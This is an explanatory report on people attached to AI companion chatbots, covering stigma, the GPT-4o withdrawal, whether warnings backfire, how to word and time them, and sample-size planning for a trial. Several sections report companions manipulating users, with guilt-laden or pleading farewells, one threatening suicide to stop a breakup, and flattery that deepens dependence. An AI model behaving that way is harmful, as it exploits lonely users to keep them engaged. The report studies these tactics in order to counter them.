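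A reminder that a companion isn't human can correct only some false beliefs about it. "You are not communicating with a human" contradicts the belief that the companion is a person, but not the belief that it is a god, that it loves the user, or that it lives in another reality. A person with one of those other beliefs could read the notice every three hours and agree with it each time. False beliefs are therefore a good reason to tell some users more about their chatbot, but a weaker reason to repeat that it isn't human.

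Some users question the relationship without seeing a reminder. Over successive model updates, one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study started to wonder whether her companion really liked her or was only programmed to seem that way. She stopped talking to him, but she was unhappy and could not stay away for more than a few days. She missed having someone to tell about her day, and compared the experience to taking drugs.

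### Shame, secrecy and defiance

Criticism from other people seems to produce more secrecy than change. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said the worst part of the relationship was that "you can't tell anyone", because people would say he was crazy. Another has many artist friends who strongly oppose AI, so he tells them he does not use it. He hates lying but feels unable to stop. He once left his companion out of shame, then returned because he was lonely.

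His friends' disapproval worked only for a while. It may also have left him worse off, since he now hides an important part of his life from people he could have confided in. If his friends wanted him to rely more on people and less on a chatbot, their criticism may have backfired. But nobody can know how much he would have told them, or used the app, if they had said nothing.

Public hostility can be much worse than disapproval from friends. One participant interviewed by Eom and colleagues posted a screenshot of a conversation with their companion and deleted it within two hours, after strangers called them psychotic. The same participant has also received rape and death threats. Another participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by members of their own support group. Eom and colleagues argue that stigma cuts users off from people who could help them think critically about the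 relationship, which makes them depend more on the companion and on other users. This is plausible, but the study did not measure users' dependence before and after they were criticised.

Secrecy also affects what users tell researchers. Pang and colleagues contacted more than 200 bloggers to find 30 interviewees. They told participants that they belonged to the same culture and that two of them had tried AI intimacy themselves. Several interviewees said they were relieved not to have to defend their attachment. Users may give more guarded answers to sceptical researchers, and may be just as guarded when a sceptical official warns them.

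Other users defy their critics. When a stranger asked one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI whether they were insane for wanting to marry a robot, the member laughed about it with their companion and turned the insult into a celebratory picture. Another wrote, "I'm retired and I can do whatever I damn well please", a nearly textbook expression of reactance. Some defend the relationship as a sensible choice. One member listed things an AI partner would never do, such as abuse them, cheat on them or take their money, and said theirs had helped more than any therapist.

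Hostile posts have also led some people to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 1.9% of the posts, or about 29, described discovering the forum through another Reddit community, often through a post that attacked the forum. One member was shocked and relieved to find "people like me" this way. In such cases, criticism gave an isolated user a group to belong to. If that strengthened the user's attachment, the criticism backfired in a way that the laboratory studies of reactance could not have detected.

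Hostility also drives people out of forums. One member told the harassers that people were leaving the group and others like it, and that bullying people who were isolated would only isolate them further. Some users also gather on Discord, where groups can be private. No study has followed those who left, so it is unclear how many moved to a private group, carried on alone or gave up their companion.

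### Do users recognise the risks and stay anyway?

Eom and colleagues report that participants who identified harms did not give up AI companionship. One said of their emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Others complained that their companions flattered them and that they had to ask explicitly for criticism. Several set rules for themselves, such as never giving a chatbot their real name or making sure they could always put it down.

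These accounts show that information about a risk does not always make someone leave. But the researchers recruited people who had used companions repeatedly or over a sustained period, mostly from AI companion forums, so anyone who had recognised a risk and quit was unlikely to take part. Some participants did act on problems they noticed. One deleted a companion after it kept producing unwanted sexual content, and another left the app Nomi because its developers were hostile to people who reported problems.

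Leaving seems fairly common. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that 108 of 439 Character.AI users, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all when they were surveyed again after about a year. Many of these people may never have been attached. Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants were more deeply involved, and seven of them had broken up with their companion, but five of those seven had gone back.

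The participants who drifted away mostly did so because their lives changed. One no longer needed his companion after his exams, and another deleted the app as she recovered from a break-up and saw more of her friends. A third found that her companion could discuss a film but not watch it with her. None of them credited a warning, which suggests that having other people to turn to matters more. Warnings may still have played a part, since people often can't say what influenced them.

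### Which users have an identity to defend?

In the studies of violent games, people who identified strongly as gamers were the most hostile to research that made gamers look bad. Some companion users are in a similar position. The members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI share a name for what they do, have moderators who guard against outsiders, and face critics who call them lonely or mad. One person compared them to "an entire city filled with people who live and love these bonds". According to a language model's classification of the forum's posts, members sought the community's approval in 28.5% of them, argued for wider acceptance in 11.4%, and warned others about risks in only 1.9%.

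These members also object to how outsiders describe them. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same forum, found that the communities disliked the word "user" because they felt it made their relationships seem less valid. When the researchers asked moderators to check a survey, questions about how human the companions seemed raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious, and the researchers removed those questions from some versions. The forum bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, on the grounds that it distracts from the relationships. A warning that a companion has no feelings would therefore raise a subject that members have agreed to avoid.

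But such forums represent a small share of companion users. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had about 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied it and more than 75,000 when Lee and colleagues did. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship, which would be more than ten million people. Even if every member of the forum were American and had a companion, they would make up less than 1% of those users. Including other forums would not raise the share much.

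Many private users seem more ambivalent than proud. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study put her phone in a drawer so she would study instead of texting her companion, and would have liked help limiting her use. Another felt guilty about her bond and was trying to break away from it. A man whose relationship had ended wished it had never happened. These people already half believe what a warning would tell them, so they are more likely to feel ashamed than to argue with it. The warning might help them only if it also made leaving easier.

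People can also feel insulted without being part of a group. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees had healthy relationships and was bothered most by the assumption that they could not get along with others. Someone like this might dismiss an otherwise accurate warning because it seems to describe a different kind of person.

The published research probably makes attached users look more defiant than they are. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could collect only top-ranked posts, the ones community members liked most. Pang and colleagues accepted only people who had posted or commented about their AI partner at least ten times. Neither study would include someone who talks to a chatbot every night and tells nobody. Identity defence is therefore a realistic concern for the minority who belong to these communities, while shame and indifference are likelier among the rest. Even for that minority,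 the studies record how people reply to critics in writing, not whether they then spend more time with their companion.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Attached users reacted most strongly in public when they lost a companion. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm and often flattering manner, from the standard menu. Many people had built their companion on GPT-4o, and they protested. OpenAI restored the model for paying users but later retired it.

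Users described the change as a bereavement. One told Eom and colleagues that it felt like the companion "being ripped out of my arms". A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI said the week without GPT-4o was crushing and the day it returned was one of the best of their life. Another applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access. These accounts are good evidence of separation distress, a standard marker of attachment. But they don't show how many ChatGPT users felt this way, because people who barely noticed the change had no reason to post about it.

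The protests also fit reactance theory, which predicts that people will fight to recover a freedom when they think they can succeed. Users had also protested in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play. According to Pang and colleagues, the moderators of a Replika forum pinned suicide hotlines, and the backlash helped persuade the company to restore the feature for existing users. In both cases, users had lost something they could get back by complaining.

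A warning is a much weaker threat than losing the companion, because the companion is still there afterwards. The GPT-4o protests therefore don't show that a banner will cause grief or organised resistance. Interviews and a survey by Lee and colleagues support this distinction, as participants found changes by technology companies more disruptive than public opinion or the views of the people around them. The sample was small, with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, and the study may overstate the difference because it grew out of the backlash over GPT-5.

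Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants saw their companion as separate from the company behind it, and blamed the company or its regulators when something went wrong. A user who lost access to GPT-4o may therefore distrust a warning from OpenAI, though no study has tested this.

Users also worked hard to get around the changes. They saved old conversations, wrote instructions to recreate a companion's personality, and moved to other services. In the posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied, one person built a replacement for a platform because they could not bear to wait for access to return. A banner is less disruptive than a missing companion, so it would probably drive away fewer people.

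Some safety measures go further than a banner but stop short of withdrawing the companion. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had been "married" to a companion for ten months when it rejected an expression of love for the first time, and the member could not stop crying. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of disrupting these relationships may depend on the kind of disruption and how companies design it. A reminder in the companion's own voice could feel like a rejection, even if it uses the same words as a banner.

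## How should a message for attached users be written and tested?

A message for attached users should probably tell them something new about the company behind their companion, suggest something small that they can do, and appear outside the conversation. It shouldn't deny that the companion cares about them or order them to give it up. Some evidence supports each of these choices, but nearly all of it comes from smokers, teenagers and people who had just met a chatbot. Researchers would need to test such a message on attached users, with about 700 in each group, to find out whether it helps or backfires.

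### Messages that expose a company's tactics

Most attached users know that their companion is an AI, but they may know less about how the company keeps them talking. Health campaigners have publicized similar tactics by tobacco and junk food companies, which gives people who hate being told what to do a reason to resist the companies rather than the campaigners.

The best-known example is "truth", a national campaign that the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000 to expose the tobacco industry's marketing to young people. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) compared smoking trends among American school students with how heavily the campaign had advertised to them. The share who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the researchers credited the campaign with about 22% of the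 fall, or 1.6 percentage points.

Nobody randomised exposure to the advertisements, and CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews such programmes, advises some caution about the results. The benefit may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no evidence that seeing the advertisements in the last year of school affected whether people had started smoking by 19 or 20. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, found that after Florida's own "truth" campaign ended, youth smoking there kept falling at first but later rose among those aged 16 or older. This research is mostly about stopping teenagers from starting to smoke, so it's weak evidence about people who are already attached to something.

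Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and their colleagues tried the same approach with junk food. In an experiment with about 500 eighth-graders, those who read about executives who profit from food they won't eat themselves chose healthier food the next day, according to Life & Letters (2016). In a later study, a longer version improved boys' choices in the school cafeteria for three months. Girls bought similar food whether they read the exposé or ordinary health education, according to UT News' *Teens’ Appetite for Rebellion Can Counter Their Appetite for Junk Food*.

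A Spanish trial with 592 adolescents, *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025), adapted Bryan's materials into a single 50-minute session. A week later, the pupils said they were eating more fruit and vegetables than before, but they had not cut down on snacks and soft drinks. If this carries over to AI companions, an exposé might get users to see more of their friends without making them chat less.

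Social media is a closer comparison. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. Some read about features that keep people engaged, such as endless scrolling. According to Pittwire (2021), the text also presented cutting back as a way to "fight back" against the companies. These students were more motivated to control their use than those who read about the benefits of cutting back or those who read nothing. So, on average, the message didn't backfire by reducing motivation. But more motivated students don't necessarily use social media less, and few teenagers love a news feed the way they might love a companion.

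### How companions respond to a goodbye

Companion companies also use tactics that a message could expose, and the best documented is how their chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. They call these 1,200 farewells real, but only the apps' replies were real, because GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat except the goodbye, which came from a list.

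Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used any, so companies can evidently avoid it.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers built, said goodbye, and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

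| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

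Anger seems to explain part of the increase. People who felt angrier sent more messages and wrote more words, but anger did not explain the extra time people stayed. Many apparently stayed just long enough to object. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The researchers did not randomise anger and asked about it only afterwards, so the link may not be causal.

The two replies that drew the most hostile responses, the plea and the grab, also left people most eager to quit. Similarly, an attached user who reads an exposé might spend the evening arguing with the companion. If a study counted only that evening's messages, the exposé would appear to have backfired, even if the user left for good the next day.

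The hint kept people chatting longest, yet they were no more inclined to quit the app than people who got a neutral reply. Exposing this tactic may add the most, because people don't seem to hold it against the app. The experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's intent roughly halved its influence also suggests that people respond to learning about a purpose they hadn't noticed. But the participants in the farewell experiments were paid and had known the chatbot for at most 15 minutes. An attached user might feel guilty about leaving, which these participants apparently did not.

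### Would users blame the company or defend the companion?

An exposé about cigarettes can clearly blame the tobacco company, but a companion app's company uses its tactics through a companion the user may love. Telling a user "it only says it misses you to keep you on the app" therefore accuses the companion as well as the company.

Chen and Hiniker's interviewees mostly blamed the company when something went wrong, but recognizing one of its tactics did not always make them angry. Their second paper, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), quotes a woman who suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She still thought he might be afraid of being ignored and might need companionship more than she did. A message exposing such tactics could make someone like her feel sorrier for the companion and stay to look after him.

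One woman is scared to try another AI relationship because her companion threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. Another woman was about to delete her companion after her exams when its farewell made her "second-guess everything".

A message therefore seems safer if it exposes things the company does in its own name. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, quote a screen that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". A user can resent that screen, the privacy terms or an overnight change to the model without thinking any less of the companion.

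The message also shouldn't overstate what anyone knows about the company's motives. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for the manipulative farewells or the farewells had emerged from training. So "companies can change this" is easier to defend than "companies designed this to trap you".

### Who should deliver it?

Attached users who hide their companion from disapproving friends might prefer to hear about the risks from someone who has had a companion too. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that 11% of posts about overusing Character.AI asked other users how to quit. This doesn't show that teenagers in general prefer advice from peers, because everyone in the study had chosen to post on Reddit.

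An experiment with smokers is less encouraging. Zulkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages*, studied 966 young American women who smoked and belonged to sexual minorities. Over four weeks, some saw messages with LGBTQ+ imagery and language, while others saw general ones. The tailored messages seemed to make women slightly more hostile to the tobacco industry, and this hostility was associated with a stronger intention to quit. But tailoring made no detectable overall difference to that intention (−0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.15). This is only indirect evidence about who should deliver a warning, because the experiment varied the style of the message rather than whether it came from a peer or an official. A former user may still be a better messenger than a health official,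 but it would be unwise to expect a large difference.

Companies have a mixed record of warning people about their own products. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) found that young people who remembered the tobacco industry's own campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", were more inclined to smoke soon. Those who remembered the "truth" campaign were less inclined to smoke and less likely to start. A court later ordered tobacco companies to advertise the harms of smoking. In *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements With Intentions*, Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020) found that smokers who had seen those advertisements were more likely to intend to quit, but no more likely to have tried.

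Both results come from surveys, one about teenagers and the other about adults, so they are only loosely comparable. They may mean that a company's warning works better when someone else decides what it says. Companion companies have to display the legal notices anyway, so lawmakers could ask former users to help write them.

### What should it offer instead?

People who chat less with AI have time to fill. The best evidence on how they use it comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and became slightly less lonely (by 0.10). Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. People who had been using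 ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but daily hours of use made no difference.

These participants were not attached users, however. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would refuse to leave a companion for that price.

Human contact is still worth suggesting. *Living with AI Companions* found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with people, although that finding is observational. The suggestion may not suit every user. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot addiction. Among people who mentioned making real connections, all four who were hooked on a companion found it helpful, but none of the three who were hooked on role-play did. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but someone who mainly wants to escape into a story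 may get more from another absorbing hobby than from contact with people.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes prompts that encourage users who share a concern with the AI to also share it with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. Nobody seems to have tested this on attached users, but it lets them keep the companion and asks for only one conversation, which should feel more manageable to people with low self-efficacy than a permanent change. Users who have nobody would need to be given an actual person to contact, since otherwise the suggestion might only remind them that they are alone.

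### When and where should it appear?

New York's law and several others require a notice after hours of continuous use. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, more and less dependent young adults differed in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long each session lasted. A three-hour timer would never reach someone who checks in with a companion for five minutes at a time, 30 times a day, but a message triggered by the number of visits in a week would.

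What the user is doing at the time also matters. A notice that interrupts a conversation about loneliness is more likely to hurt. Someone who has just said goodbye has already decided to stop, so a message at that point supports their own choice. But many people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in only 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, though they were more common in long conversations. A screen before the first chat of the day would reach people who don't say goodbye.

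The message should appear in a banner or on a separate screen, because users can take a warning in the companion's own voice as a rejection. The message doesn't have to come from the company. *Safety Nudges* (2026) explores notices that a third-party tool shows during ordinary chatbot conversations. Researchers could use such a tool to test a warning without the company's help.

### Rewriting a blunt warning

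A warning might read, "Your AI companion is not real and cannot love you. AI companions cause loneliness and addiction. You must stop relying on them and talk to real people."

| Change | New wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first sentence | None | It insults the companion, and users already know they are talking to an AI |
| State the harm accurately | "People who use chatbots mainly for company tend to report lower well-being, though nobody yet knows why." | Users who feel better after chatting will dismiss an exaggerated claim |
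| Add a fact about the companies | "In 2025, researchers said goodbye 1,000 times to five popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used guilt, pressure or teasing hints to keep them talking. Companies can change this." | The warning contains little news and puts all the blame on the user |
| Replace the order with a suggestion | "If something is on your mind, you could tell one person you trust as well as your companion." | Orders provoke reactance, and giving up a companion may seem impossible |
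| Add someone to contact | "If there is nobody you want to tell, you can reach a trained listener here." | Isolated users may feel worse |

The finished message should begin with the fact about the companies and end with the suggestion and the contact, because people seem to recover sooner from a threat to their freedom when it comes last. It should leave out "The choice is yours", which may not help when a message is already gentle. It should also leave out praise for the reader, which made gamers less hostile in public but no more likely to believe a study.

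At about 80 words, the rewrite is too long for a banner. Users can easily dismiss its honest line about well-being, so this gentler version may be more likely than the blunt one to have no effect. The fact about goodbyes will go out of date and would be unfair to an app such as Flourish. A regulator could solve both problems by auditing each app regularly and requiring the company to display its own app's figure.

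### A trial that could detect a backfire

The trial should recruit adults who have had an AI companion for at least six months. For the first two weeks, researchers would log their use and measure their attachment with a questionnaire. They would then randomly assign people to get no extra message, a standard risk warning, or the rewritten message, and show the messages weekly for six weeks. A survey three months later would show whether any effect lasted.

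In places such as New York, where the law already requires reminders for everyone, the best comparison group researchers can have is one that gets no message beyond those reminders. They could get a cleaner comparison by recruiting people in places without that requirement.

The researchers would also have to state the message's aim in advance. If the aim is for users to depend less exclusively on the companion, the five possible outcomes would look like this:

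| Outcome | Compared with attached users who got no message |
|---|---|
| It works | They confide in people more, or visit the companion less |
| It does nothing | Any difference is too small to matter |
| It annoys | They are angry about the message but behave the same |
| It causes distress | They are more distressed, whatever happens to their use |
| It backfires | They confide in people less, visit the companion more or grow more attached |

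Logging chatbot use is feasible. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, researchers collected Replika chats from participants who agreed to share them, and invited people to another survey four weeks after the final interview. A trial of warnings would also need screen-time records from people's phones to detect users who switch to a different companion app.

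Dropout could hide a backfire if the people most upset by a warning leave the study. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey of the main study. Researchers should ask participants at the start for permission to keep logging their companion use if they stop answering surveys, and should contact anyone who stops responding.

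Participants should complete a short distress questionnaire every week, with a clinician available to call anyone whose answers are worrying. An independent committee should be able to stop a message early. Suppose that halfway through the trial, with 350 people in each group, 14 unwarned users (4%) have reported a severe rise in distress. If 24 people in a warned group have reported one, the committee should withdraw the message, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. This is a looser standard than researchers would use to declare that a message works, because stopping a harmless message is a much less serious mistake than continuing a harmful one. The committee should review any suicide attempt immediately, whatever the totals.

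### How many people would it need?

For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size d, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophancy warning changed people's intention to return to a chatbot by 0.15, which is a reasonable effect to plan for. The formula gives about 700 people per group for an effect of that size. The 95% confidence interval would then extend about 0.1 on either side of the estimate, so a result close to zero would rule out a backfire of 0.15. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3, but the effect they found on loneliness was a third of that.

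A trial needs many more people to show that a warning affects attached users differently from others than to show that it has an effect overall. Researchers would have to estimate the effect separately in each group and subtract one estimate from the other. If the groups are equal in size, each estimate uses only half the sample, and the difference has twice the variance of either estimate, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people. If few participants are attached, the trial needs even more, because the estimate for attached users is then very imprecise.

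| What a trial with two groups should detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.15 among attached users, recruited directly | 1,400 |
| A difference of 0.15 between attached and other users, in equal numbers | 5,600 |
| The same difference, if one participant in ten is attached | 15,500 |

Recruiting attached users directly is therefore much cheaper, and it also lets researchers test whether a warning backfires on them. A difference between the warning's effects on attached users and on everyone else isn't enough to establish that, because a warning that helped attached users by 0.05 and everyone else by 0.20 would produce a difference of 0.15 without backfiring on anyone.

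More reliable measurement also reduces the number of people a trial needs. If a scale has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 40% of the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.15 shrinks to about 0.12, and each group needs about 1,160 people. At a reliability of 0.9, each group needs about 775. Adjusting for people's earlier scores reduces the number too. If logged use before and after the message correlates at 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed to detect a change in use.

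With three groups and 20% dropout, the trial would have to enrol about 2,600 attached users. Researchers could recruit them quickly on companion forums but would miss people who keep the relationship secret, so they should also screen ordinary chatbot users. If one in ten of those is attached, finding 2,600 this way would mean screening about 26,000 people. That is a large task but not an unreasonable one, since Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to enrol 625, and a screening questionnaire takes each person only a few minutes.
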